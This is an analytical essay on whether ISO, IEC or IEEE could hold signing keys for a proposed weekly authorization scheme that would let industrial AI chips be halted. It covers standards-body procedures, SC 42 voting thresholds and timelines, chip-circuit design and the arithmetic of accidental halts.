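# Could ISO, IEC or IEEE Hold the Keys to the World's AI Chips?

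## What standards bodies are and why they might be asked to sign

A standards body writes voluntary technical rules by agreement among its participants. Three of the best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Their committees wrote the rules for shipping containers, much of the world's electrical equipment, and Wi-Fi. In the past decade they have also started writing rules for artificial intelligence.

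In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in the blog post *d/acc* (2025) that industrial AI chips should run only while three "major international bodies" sign an approval every week. He did not name the bodies. ISO, IEC and IEEE are obvious candidates because they are international, technical and civilian. Whether they would be good ones depends on what they do, and most people outside the field have only a vague idea of that.

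### Voluntary rules that become binding

ISO and IEC define a standard as a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use", is drafted by consensus and is approved by a recognized body. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, adopts this definition. Railway gauge is the textbook example. Railway companies have good reason to agree on one because trains cannot run on track of the wrong width. Safety and ethics standards lack that built-in incentive. Much of their benefit goes to people other than the company that pays for compliance, so companies usually need pressure from regulators or customers, or concern for their own reputation, to adopt them.

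ISO's standards are voluntary, so ISO cannot make anyone follow them, but governments and buyers can. A legislature may cite a standard in a statute, which makes following it a legal duty and spares the regulator from writing the technical detail. The European Union's AI Act does not make standards mandatory, but a company that follows certain European standards is presumed to comply with the law. A buyer can also write a standard into a contract, and a supplier who ignores it is then in breach. The World Trade Organization (WTO) encourages governments to base technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions.

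In all these cases, someone outside the standards body enforces the standard. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a former Oxford research centre, made this division of labour central to its case for AI standards, in which standards bodies build agreement among experts and other institutions enforce the result. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation, takes the same view. Its policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) recommends that governments cite standards in their rules but warns that standards are "not a substitute for the role of governments".

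Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, though not necessarily unanimity. The *Directives* that govern ISO and IEC committees describe it as requiring "the resolution of substantial objections" (ISO/IEC, 2026). A committee can therefore overrule one stubborn delegate, but a bloc with a serious technical complaint can delay a text for a long time.

### Who belongs to ISO, IEC and IEEE

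ISO covers most industries, and IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. Both are non-governmental organizations with headquarters in Geneva, and their members are national bodies, one per country. ISO has reported 173 members, of which only the full members have complete voting rights. Each full member has one vote whatever the size of its economy, according to ISO/TC 154's *Help & FAQ*. Companies cannot join, but they take part by sending experts through their country's national body.

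National bodies differ considerably in their ties to the state. According to ISO, many of its members are part of their government or have a government mandate, while others are private. The American member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, while the Chinese member is the Standardization Administration of China, a government agency.

Because information technology falls between ISO and IEC, the two run a joint committee for it, JTC 1. The rule of one vote per country also applies there, and a country with separate ISO and IEC members must send a single delegation. JTC 1's subcommittee 42, usually written SC 42, handles artificial intelligence. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), JTC 1 proposed SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok, and SC 42 first met in April 2018. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating countries and 25 observers. ANSI provides the secretariat,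 and ISO lists an American, Wael Diab, as chair until the end of 2027. In late 2024 the leaders of SC 42's five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. Outside organizations, including IEEE, the European Commission, the OECD and the WTO, follow and contribute to the work without a vote.

SC 42 deals with vocabulary, data quality, testing, risk management and the governance of AI inside organizations, and does little work on hardware. In April 2022 the subcommittee approved a project for an overview of machine learning computing devices, which seems to be about as close as it has come to the chips in Buterin's proposal.

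IEEE is a professional society of engineers. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association, has no national bodies, and individuals and companies join directly. Some projects give each person a vote, and others give each organization one. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) describes the working groups behind the IEEE 7000 series, a family of standards on AI ethics and transparency, as a mix of industry experts, academics and policymakers. American and Chinese engineers and firms can take part, but neither country has a seat. This prevents governments from voting as blocs, but it also means that no government has formally agreed to anything when an IEEE ballot passes.

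### Writing, certifying, accrediting, enforcing

People often call a product "ISO certified", a phrase that combines several jobs that different organizations do. For example, the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organization should run its AI work, such as assessing risks, documenting data and communicating with customers. The subcommittee SC 42 wrote the standard, and its only further job is to revise it.

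Suppose a software company wants to show a hospital that it meets ISO/IEC 42001. It hires a certification body, typically an auditing firm, which examines the company and issues a certificate if the audit goes well. Certification is a written finding by an independent assessor that a product or organization meets a standard. ISO issues no certificates and does not let anyone use its logo in connection with them. (IEC and IEEE do sponsor certification schemes of their own.)

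The hospital may then wonder whether the auditor is competent. Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor is competent to certify, and it usually comes from a national accreditation body. It is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that an auditor without it may still be reputable.

If the company lied to its auditor and a patient is harmed, regulators can fine the company, prosecutors can charge it and the hospital can sue. ISO can do none of these things. When someone complains to ISO about a false certificate, it offers to help the parties talk, and it accepts no liability.

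A weekly signature for AI chips doesn't fit neatly into any of these jobs. It resembles certification, since someone assesses the state of the world and gives written approval, but it works as enforcement because the machines stop without it.

### What a chip authorization is

An authorization is a signed digital message that lets an AI chip keep running for a fixed period. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likens it to a temporary password. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that places thousands of small security circuits inside each chip. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to a key holder, a body whose secret key can sign authorizations and which can therefore withhold them. The key holder signs the number and returns it. The circuit checks the signature against a matching public key that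 the manufacturer has built permanently into the silicon, and adds to a stored allowance if the signature is genuine. Every computation uses up some of the allowance, and when it reaches zero the circuit blocks operations the chip needs. Petrie chose this arrangement because a chip that needs regular permission stops without any command, and nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip in an unknown building with no internet connection.

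### The case for standards bodies as signers, and the doubts

Buterin wanted international signers, at least one of them with no military affiliation. ISO and IEC fit that description well. American and Chinese delegations already sit in the same AI subcommittee under the same voting rule, which a new treaty organization would have to negotiate from scratch. ISO and IEC standards also have special status under WTO rules, so most governments have dealt with the two bodies for decades. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and heard that the bodies active in this field have a strong reputation with governments and industry. FHI credits international standards bodies with spreading cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. JTC 1 also has a separate subcommittee for information security, so ISO and IEC already work with people who understand how to protect a secret key.

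The most obvious doubt is whether standards bodies could act quickly enough. Roberts and Ziosi report that an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Buterin's scheme would require about 78 to 156 weekly signatures in that time.

This comparison is a little unfair, since signing a message is much less work than writing a standard. A duty officer in Geneva with a secure key could do it in a minute. But the reputation of these bodies rests on their procedure, in which dozens of countries argue over a text and mostly come to accept it. If one official decides alone, the signature carries little of the legitimacy that made ISO attractive. Roberts and Ziosi see a similar trade-off in existing fast-track procedures, which are still slow compared with AI development and raise the risk of corporate capture because fewer people scrutinize the text. A body could try to avoid this trade-off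 by agreeing in advance on the conditions under which it would stop signing, but someone would still have to judge, within days, whether those conditions had been met.

The current *Directives* are poorly suited to this kind of work. They cover proposals, drafts, ballots, maintenance, meetings and appeals, but contain no emergency procedure. They discourage delegations from raising substantial comments for the first time at a meeting, because the others then have no chance to consult at home. They also encourage national bodies to abstain when opinion in their country is divided. These rules make sense for a standard that may stay in use for a decade. In an emergency, however, nearly all the relevant information is new, and many countries would be divided. If the committee could not decide, a chip waiting for its signature would remain unsigned, just as if the committee had refused.

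The *Directives* are also a formal obstacle. They require the scope of every technical committee to begin with "Standardization of" or "Standardization in the field of", and a subcommittee has to stay within its parent's scope. SC 42 therefore could not simply vote to take on the job. The leadership of ISO and IEC would have to create a new body or change the rules.

Industry influence may be harder to fix than any of this. Companies pay many of the experts who draft the standards. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted people paid by Big Tech to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Others described large companies placing experts in several national committees at once, which lets a single firm shape the votes of several countries. Some of the biggest technology companies are also the biggest buyers of AI chips, so they would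 have a direct stake in every signature. However, interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the process.

The last doubt concerns enforcement. Standards bodies have never been able to compel anyone, but a chip that needs their signature would enforce their decisions. That raises a question of legitimacy, because a private association would gain a power over the economy that no legislature had granted it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which discussed a similar multiparty scheme in 2024, warned that it could give every party with a veto "enormous power". It suggested government regulators, independent auditors or an unnamed international body for the role.

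Nobody appears to have publicly proposed ISO, IEC or IEEE as key holders since Buterin's post. Petrie treats the choice of authorizer as outside the paper's scope but mentions domestic regulators or the countries in an international agreement as options. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose that a national regulator or treaty body issue the licences. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) allows for anyone from the chip's owner up to a quorum of states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves the choice of institution as an open research question and gives a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, as its example. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review, also mentions the nuclear model and judges the international proposals to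 be conceptual or in early negotiation at best.

When this literature mentions standards bodies, it treats them as writers of standards. A December 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested that the US government's standards institute work with bodies such as IEEE on security standards for AI hardware, but it gave those bodies no part in deciding which chips may run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) expects ISO and IEC to go on writing standards for AI developers, though it also relays an argument that government AI safety institutes could do this faster, with some loss of perceived legitimacy.

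## Buterin's proposal for three weekly signatures

Buterin proposes the signature scheme in two sentences of *d/acc*, a long post mainly about his programme of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". This means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority. Critics in the AI safety community had objected that such a programme needs decades, while dangerous AI may be only a few years away. Buterin found this objection the most compelling, and asked what regulation to support if AI risk is high and the danger is perhaps five years away.

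Buterin's first choice was legal liability. Users, deployers and developers could all have to pay for damage, and so could the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. The chip scheme is a fallback in case liability proves too weak. It is meant to give people time to prepare by cutting the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort can be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

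### What the scheme contains

Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted component that checks for the three weekly signatures, and consumer hardware would not. Cryptographers call a rule that requires all three signatures 3-of-3, and one that requires any two of them 2-of-3. Buterin's condition that at least one signer have no military affiliation would, read literally, allow the other two to have one.

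The same three signatures would work on every industrial chip in the world, so the bodies could not approve one company's machines and refuse another's. They also could not exempt a military from a shutdown. This matters to Buterin because he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects any government's safety law to exempt its own.

The bodies could still sign in secret and pass the signatures to a favoured army. Buterin suggests an optional check to prevent this. The chip would also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can edit, where anyone could copy them. A zero-knowledge proof is a short piece of mathematics that shows a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

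Buterin expects the scheme to have few side effects. Until a crisis came, the ability to pause would do developers little harm. Home laptops would not need kill switches, and people would resist extending the scheme to them because going online every week would be a nuisance. Inspectors could check hardware at random. The scheme would be only a "temporary stopgap", as Buterin calls it, because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

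The signers are international because Buterin dislikes plans in which one side decides for everyone. The 2025 post criticizes Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits on its computers. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin similarly objected to a plan in which safety-minded AI companies race ahead, pause among themselves and then release an AI they have made safe. "Scott" is the blogger Scott Alexander, whose own idea for controlling chips appears in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Under Alexander's "Plan A", either China or the United States could halt the chips in data centres at any time, and no civilian body would hold a key.

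### How a chip would check the signatures

Buterin's post does not describe the circuit. The design by Petrie supplies most of it, although its circuits check a single authorizer's signature and the paper leaves approval by several parties to future work. Adapted to three signers, the weekly routine would go roughly like this:

1. Each body uses its secret key to sign the same short message, for instance "industrial AI chips may run in week 23", and publishes the result.
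2. A data centre downloads the message and passes it to all its chips. A site with no internet connection could receive it on a memory stick, since Al Ramiah and colleagues note that authorizations can also travel on physical media.
3. Each security circuit in the chip checks the three signatures against three built-in public keys, where Petrie's circuits need only one.
4. The circuit checks that the message is new, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
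5. If all the checks succeed, the circuit tops up its allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. When the allowance runs out, the circuit stops doing some small job, and Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends data left or right.

Petrie estimates that each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 copies would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the copies without damaging the ordinary circuitry around them.

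Step 4 is difficult because Buterin wants the same message to work on every chip. Petrie's random numbers prevent reuse, but they also tie each authorization to one circuit in one chip. A shared message cannot contain any chip's random number, so the chip needs some other way to recognize an old message.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests numbering the authorizations and having the chip reject any number lower than the last one it used. But a chip that had spent forty weeks in a warehouse could use forty saved weekly authorizations one after another, and keep running for most of a year after the signers had stopped. Preventing this would probably require a clock inside the chip that its owner cannot turn back.

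A clock would also prevent owners from stretching their allowance. Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), gives an example authorization for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At 1.65 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an AI chip, that lasts almost exactly a week. But if the chip stops counting while it is idle, an owner who uses it a tenth of the time can make the allowance last ten weeks.

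In other ways Buterin's version is simpler. Petrie estimates that a system might issue two billion authorizations a day, assuming a million chips, a thousand circuits per chip and two authorizations per circuit per day. Only an automated server could sign that many. Buterin's scheme needs three signatures a week for the whole world, few enough for a person to make each one by hand. It also requires no data to leave the data centre, whereas Petrie's chips would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which might worry the operators of isolated sites.

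#### Forged, stolen and lost keys

Anyone who could forge the signatures could keep chips running through a halt. Petrie's main design uses the popular elliptic-curve signatures, and news from December 2026 makes that choice look risky. The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to move at once to newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, reads this as a sign that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are likely broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported a calmer joint statement in which US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

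Most systems can change their cryptography with a software update, but a chip cannot if the method is wired into its silicon. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of circuit in each chip, some of them quantum-resistant. The three signers could also each use a different method, so that a forger would have to break all three instead of just one.

Some of Petrie's backup circuits use a secret shared by the chip and the authorizer instead of public keys. Each circuit needs its own secret, or an attacker who extracted one could unlock many chips. Each circuit therefore also needs its own authorization, so the signers could again approve some chips and refuse others.

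Under 3-of-3, a thief who steals one key can sign in that body's name, which cancels its veto, but the other two bodies can still refuse to sign. Losing a key is much worse, because if one body destroys its only copy, nobody can ever authorize the chips again. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places.

### How long until a halt would work

A halt stops only the chips that contain the circuit. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* estimated that new chips could have a hardware version in two to four years. It would take more time for older chips to become a small share of total computing power. Luke Emberson and David Owen, cited in Petrie's 2025 paper, found that the stock of computing power in Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months. If that pace continued and every new chip had the circuit, chips without it would make up a tenth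 of total computing power after about 33 months and a hundredth after about 66.

A 90% cut would therefore become possible roughly five to seven years after work began, or somewhat sooner if old chips wear out quickly. Buterin was preparing for a danger perhaps five years away. Updating firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would be quicker. In the best case, an update could reach new chips and many already sold within about 12 months, though Petrie warns that skilled attackers with physical access might defeat it.

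### What happens when a committee cannot decide

The scheme needs a default rule for weeks in which a key holder reaches no decision. For a slow committee, this default matters more than any other part of the design.

Suppose a committee needs twelve weeks to get from a proposal to a completed vote, which is quick for a standards body. If every signature needs a fresh decision, the committee must have about twelve ballots open at once, each on whether chips may run in a week three months ahead. Nobody can know that far ahead whether running them will be safe, so the votes would mean little. If any ballot ended in deadlock, every industrial AI chip worldwide would stop, even if no delegate wanted that.

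The opposite default is to sign every week unless the committee has voted to withhold. Deadlock then doesn't interrupt the signatures, but after a warning the committee keeps signing for about twelve weeks while it debates. Either of the other two bodies can still halt the chips during those weeks, because the 3-of-3 rule requires every signature.

As a rough calculation, suppose that in a real emergency each of three bodies independently has a 50% chance of refusing to sign within the week. If one refusal is enough to halt the chips, the chance of a halt that week is 87.5%. It falls to 75% if one of the three is a committee that keeps signing until its vote ends, and the vote takes longer than a week. Under a 2-of-3 rule, where a halt needs two refusals, the same substitution cuts the chance from 50% to 25%.

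The committee could still be useful later, but only if someone else had already started a pause. Buterin wants a pause of one to two years, and a fast body that started one would come under enormous pressure to end it. If a committee of many countries voted in week twelve to withhold its signature too, the pause would be much harder to undo.

A halt also needs a rule for ending it. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) model a system in which the people an AI agent affects decide each period whether it may run, by pledging a special currency for or against. A signed compute licence enforces the result. The agent is initially switched off, and its licence expires at the end of each period, so the agent stops if support is too weak. Starting the agent takes a larger margin of support than keeping it running, which prevents it from repeatedly switching on and off when opinion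 is closely divided.

A committee could copy this by signing by default while chips are running and withholding signatures by default after a halt. The drawback is that correcting a mistaken halt would take as long as any other vote. Buterin's concern is also catastrophic harm, but Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm from their model and say that a separately certified safety limit must override the vote in those cases.

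### The arithmetic of accidental halts

In most weeks nobody wants a halt, but a body may still fail to sign because an official falls ill, a server breaks, or a committee deadlocks. Let $p$ be the chance that a given body misses a given week, and assume for now that misses are independent. Under 3-of-3, the chips run all year without a halt only if all three bodies sign in all 52 weeks, which takes 156 signatures, so the chance of at least one halt is $1-(1-p)^{156}$. Under 2-of-3, a halt requires at least two misses in the same week, which has probability $3p^2-2p^3$ in any given week.

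| Chance that each body misses a week | Accidental halt within a year, 3-of-3 | Accidental halt within a year, 2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 14% | about 0.016% |
| 1% | about 79% | about 1.5% |

A body that misses 1% of weeks fails about once every two years, which would be a good record for most committees. With three such bodies, all of which must sign, an accidental miss would probably stop the world's industrial AI chips within a year. To keep the yearly risk of this under 1%, each body could miss no more than about one week in 15,500, or one week in 300 years. Buterin's claim that the ability to pause does little harm until someone uses it depends on the bodies being about that reliable.

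Assuming that the three bodies miss weeks independently makes 2-of-3 look more reliable than it is. They could fail together if they used the same signing software or closed for the same holiday. If all three always missed the same weeks, a weekly miss rate of 0.1% would give a yearly risk of about 5% under either rule.

Moving to 2-of-3 would also remove each body's veto. The bodies could keep their vetoes if each signature stayed valid for two weeks and they still signed weekly. A halt would then take two consecutive misses by the same body, and at a miss rate of 0.1% the yearly risk would fall to about 0.016%, the same as under 2-of-3. A deliberate halt would take effect up to a week later than with one-week signatures. Chips could also slow down instead of stopping when their authorization runs out, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* allows for. Slowing every chip to a tenth of its speed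 would still achieve Buterin's 90% reduction.

The two-week rule protects against illness and broken servers, which can be dealt with within days. It does little about deadlock, since a committee that cannot agree this week will probably not agree next week either. To be reliable enough for 3-of-3, a committee would have to sign by default, which would make it useless in the first weeks of an emergency.

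### Five tests for a key holder

A body that could safely hold one of the three keys would have to pass five tests.

*Speed* requires that the body be able to withhold its signature within about a week of learning something alarming, and that it sign on time in every ordinary week. Automatic signing meets the second requirement but doesn't help with the first.

*Independence from industry* means that companies that make, buy or run AI chips cannot determine the outcome, whether by paying the experts who vote, filling the committee or threatening to sue. Most of these companies would want the signature to go through, since a halt would stop their own machines along with everyone else's. A body they controlled would therefore seldom cause a halt, even when one was needed.

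A government behind in the AI race might want a halt, because it would hurt its rivals more. *Independence from any one government* means that no single state can use its laws, sanctions, money or delegates to make the body sign or refuse. Buterin's condition that one signer have no military affiliation is weaker, because an agency that employs no soldiers can still take orders from a ministry.

*Authority to make a decision stick* matters even when the chip enforces the decision, because a government could order manufacturers to leave the circuit out of the next generation, police could seize the key, or the body's own members could overturn the decision on appeal. The test is whether governments, companies and members would accept a refusal to sign that cost them a great deal of money for a year or more.

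*Accountability for error* means that someone can find a mistake, correct it quickly and answer for it. A wrongful halt has obvious victims, who have lawyers and can add up their losses, but a wrongful signature may do harm that nobody can trace to it, or harm so large that no lawsuit could follow. A body that fears only lawsuits will therefore lean towards signing. Accountability also conflicts with both kinds of independence, because anyone with the power to punish a body for its mistakes can use the same power to influence its decisions.

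## ISO/IEC's AI committee and the time it takes to decide

SC 42 is the obvious first candidate for the five tests. It has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and in mid-2026 ISO's website listed 43 published documents and 49 in development. A few of them are relevant to a halt. The published ones include a document on the controllability of automated AI systems and the overview of machine learning computing devices. Projects on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and on what an AI incident report should contain were still at an early stage.

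The full committee meets twice a year, usually in April or May and in October, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's published history. Between meetings, working groups draft texts and countries vote by correspondence. Someone who raised an alarm in November would wait about five months for the next regular meeting.

### From proposal to publication

Since 5 October 2026, every ISO and IEC committee has worked under a single edition of the *Directives*. ISO told committees in a May 2026 letter that the new edition would replace separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1 (ISO, 2026). Under the ISO/IEC rules, a new standard goes through six main stages.

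| Stage | What happens | Time allowed for votes or comments | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A country or other eligible proposer asks the committee to take on a project | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, with at least five offering experts |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | None | Consensus in the working group |
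| Committee | Countries comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks, though the chair may skip the stage | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the participating countries' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final draft | 6 weeks | The same as at enquiry |
| Publication | The offices in Geneva correct and publish the text | Up to 6 weeks | No vote |

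At their default lengths, the voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks. Drafting and answering comments take up the rest. After an enquiry vote, for example, the secretariat has up to 16 weeks to prepare the final text, and the Geneva offices then have up to 12 weeks to send it out. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months is cancelled automatically unless it gets an extension of up to a year.

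Two other rules would be awkward in an emergency. Members may not formally discuss a draft at official meetings while it is out for a vote, so the committee could not debate new evidence that arrived during a 12-week ballot. Any two participating countries can also force a meeting if they disagree with the chair's decision on what to do after an enquiry vote. They have eight weeks to object, and an online committee meeting normally needs eight weeks' notice, so two countries could delay the process by about 16 weeks.

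### How many countries can block a draft

Suppose all 45 participating countries vote yes or no on an enquiry draft, and nobody else votes. The draft passes with 11 no votes (24.4%) but fails with 12 (26.7%), because more than a quarter of the votes are then negative. Under the two-thirds rule alone, it would take 16 no votes to block the draft.

The number of opponents needed changes if other countries vote. Observers can vote at the enquiry and approval stages, as can national bodies that don't follow SC 42. If all 25 observers vote yes, 12 noes are 17% of the 70 votes, and opponents need 16 participating countries to vote no. That would leave 29 of 45 in favour, just under two-thirds.

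No single government can block a draft under these rules, but 12 together can. That is fewer than half the number of EU member states, though not all of those states necessarily participate in SC 42. If the committee signed by default and needed this kind of vote to withhold its signature, 12 countries could keep the chips running against the wishes of the other 33. If it needed the same vote to sign, those 12 could stop the chips.

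A vote against a draft counts only if the country submits technical comments with it. This rule makes sense for a standard on data quality, where it discourages countries from blocking a text for commercial or diplomatic reasons. But the main objections to halting AI chips would be economic and political. A country that voted no because a halt would severely damage its cloud industry might have its vote excluded. If the country and the committee's officers could not agree on whether its comments were technical, the dispute would go to the technical management board, which oversees the committees in ISO or IEC.

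SC 42 can also make ordinary decisions by a simple majority of the participating countries that vote. The chair has no vote, and a tie leads to more discussion. A resolution to withhold a signature is more like these decisions than like a standard, and it would be easier to pass than a standard. But it could pass by 23 votes to 22, with little of the broad agreement that gives ISO and IEC standards their standing.

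### Four years for ISO/IEC 42001

The AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 shows how long the process takes in practice.

- **October 2019:** SC 42, meeting in Tokyo, set up an advisory group on a possible standard.
- **April 2020:** It approved a justification study, which makes the case for such a project.
- **October 2020:** It approved the project plan and gave the work to a working group.
- **2 January 2023:** The British public's chance to comment on the enquiry draft closed, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British website that follows AI standards.
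- **22 September 2023:** The final draft was ready, according to the listing in iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023).
- **6 October to 1 December 2023:** National bodies voted on the final draft, whose cover, in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), carries both dates.
- **18 December 2023:** ISO and IEC published the standard, as recorded in Genorma's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), an online catalogue entry.

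Publication came about 50 months after the advisory group and 38 months after the project plan. Counted from the project plan, the final vote opened about 35 months in, just within today's 36-month limit.

The final vote lasted eight weeks, and publication followed 17 days later. The current rules cut that vote to six weeks, which would have saved only two weeks. Shorter ballots would also do little to speed up the work before the vote. About nine months passed between the British deadline for comments and the start of the final vote, while the committee dealt with comments from around the world and produced a new text.

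The four years SC 42 took over ISO/IEC 42001 aren't a fair measure of how fast it can work, because that standard was never urgent. But documents more closely related to safety have also moved slowly. At a meeting in April 2023, the committee agreed to hold a proposal ballot on guidance for human oversight of AI systems, and by mid-2026 the guidance had only reached the final-draft stage. Requirements for AI in functional safety, meaning systems whose failure could hurt people, went to a proposal ballot after the same meeting and had only reached the committee stage. SC 42 published its main vocabulary standard in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. In mid-2026 the amendment covering generative AI was still unpublished, although the enquiry vote on it had closed.

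### A warning on a Monday

Suppose SC 42 receives a credible warning and a proposed text on Monday 7 December 2026, every officer acts the same day, every ballot passes first time and nobody asks for changes. The table gives the earliest date each route could produce an agreed text.

| Route | Steps | Earliest date | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent question | 4 weeks for objections | 4 January 2027 | Every participating country, with silence counting as agreement |
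| Resolution at an online meeting | 8 weeks' notice | 1 February 2027 | A majority of participating countries voting |
| Publicly Available Specification, from an existing document | 8-week ballot | 1 February 2027 | A majority of participating countries voting |
| Publicly Available Specification, written by the committee | 4-week consent question and 8-week ballot | 1 March 2027 | No objections to starting, then a majority |
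| International Workshop Agreement | 90 days' notice and a one-day workshop | 8 March 2027 | Consensus among those who attend |
| Adoption of an existing document as an International Standard | 4-week and 12-week ballots | 29 March 2027 | Two-thirds to start, then the enquiry thresholds |
| New International Standard, skipping every stage that can be skipped | 8-week and 12-week ballots | 26 April 2027 | Two-thirds to start, then the enquiry thresholds |
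| New International Standard, with every vote and comment period at its default length | 38 weeks of votes and comments | 30 August 2027 | The thresholds at every stage |

The consent question is the fastest route, but it is meant for matters "expected to contain no controversial issues". If one country objects, the secretary has to withdraw the question and put the matter to a vote. The committee could approve a halt this way only if none of the 45 governments and national bodies objected during a four-week period that included Christmas.

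A Publicly Available Specification is a document that a committee can publish when there is "an urgent market need". It needs only a simple majority, must not conflict with an existing International Standard, and lasts at most six years. If another organization has already published a suitable text, the chair can start the eight-week ballot without asking the committee first. SC 42 could use this route to endorse danger thresholds written by, for example, a government AI safety institute. The route is fast because another organization has already worked out the content, but if countries wanted more than editorial changes, the committee would have to hold another ballot.

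An International Workshop Agreement avoids national voting. Anyone, including a company, can propose a workshop. If the technical management board approves, any organization can register to take part, and the text the participants agree on is published without a further vote. The organizers must seek a balance of interests, but the workshop counts as international if people from more than one country attend. This route gives up the equal votes of the United States and China, which made SC 42 attractive.

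The COVID-19 pandemic tested how quickly ISO could respond under pressure. ISO published ISO/PAS 45005, its guidance on working safely during the pandemic, in December 2020, about nine months after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. The guidance used one of the fast routes, the Publicly Available Specification. The nine months include some time before any committee took up the job, but that is part of the response time too. By then, employers had been improvising or following national guidance since the spring.

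SC 42 was much quicker to change how it meets. It met in person for five days in Tokyo in October 2019, then online over two weeks in April 2020. But moving a meeting online needs the agreement of only a few people, not the dozens of countries that must agree on a new text.

The speed test allows about a week to decide, but even on the best assumptions SC 42 needs four weeks for an unopposed decision and eight for a controversial one. By 1 February, eight weekly signatures would have come due since the warning arrived.

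### Who can act between ballots

SC 42 could still pass the speed test if someone had the power to decide on its behalf. Several people and boards can act between ballots, but they mostly decide procedural matters.

The chair decides whether a draft has consensus, whether to skip the committee stage and, after consulting others, whether to shorten a proposal ballot. But a chair who believed a warning could not announce it in the committee's name, because the rules let committee leaders speak publicly only about consensus already reached, and only at official press events. The Geneva offices write and issue the press releases.

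The chair and the committee's secretary can also propose a correction to a published standard if it contains an error that could lead to unsafe use, and the Geneva offices decide whether to issue it. Under a procedure introduced in 2026, test laboratories and certifiers can ask how a standard applies, and a working group that accepts the question has four weeks to answer. SC 42 could in theory publish a standard listing the conditions for a halt and then use this procedure to settle how to read one of them. But the answer cannot change the standard, and if the group cannot agree, the question is held over until the committee's next meeting.

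Ad hoc groups have no minimum notice periods. SC 42's leaders could probably gather one on a video call the day after a warning, and it might produce a very good assessment by the end of the week. But the assessment would only be advice, and the committee would still have to vote.

The secretaries-general of ISO and IEC have something closer to an emergency power. The rules forbid departures from procedure unless a secretary-general or a technical management board authorizes them, which implies that either can authorize one. A secretary-general might use this to cut an eight-week ballot to five days. It is much less clear whether an authorized departure could let one official decide in place of the countries.

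The technical management boards can act more freely than SC 42. They create and close technical committees, approve their scopes, and hear appeals. They also vote by correspondence, as the ISO board did on 16 January 2026 to set up a joint ISO/IEC committee on digital product passports (ISO, 2026). That vote was probably the quick final step of a longer process, because national bodies normally have 12 weeks to reply to a proposal for a new technical committee. Still, a board that can pass resolutions without meeting would be better suited than SC 42 to hold a key. But neither board has a mandate to use one, and the members would need to be available every week of the year.

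### American officers, Chinese projects and unnamed employers

The United States holds SC 42's two top offices, the chair and the secretariat, and ANSI also appoints the committee's manager. Wael Diab has been chair since 2017. The rules now limit a chair to nine years in total, so another extension after 2027 looks unlikely. The secretariat nominates the chair, and two-thirds of the countries voting in JTC 1 must approve the nominee. The new rules encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries.

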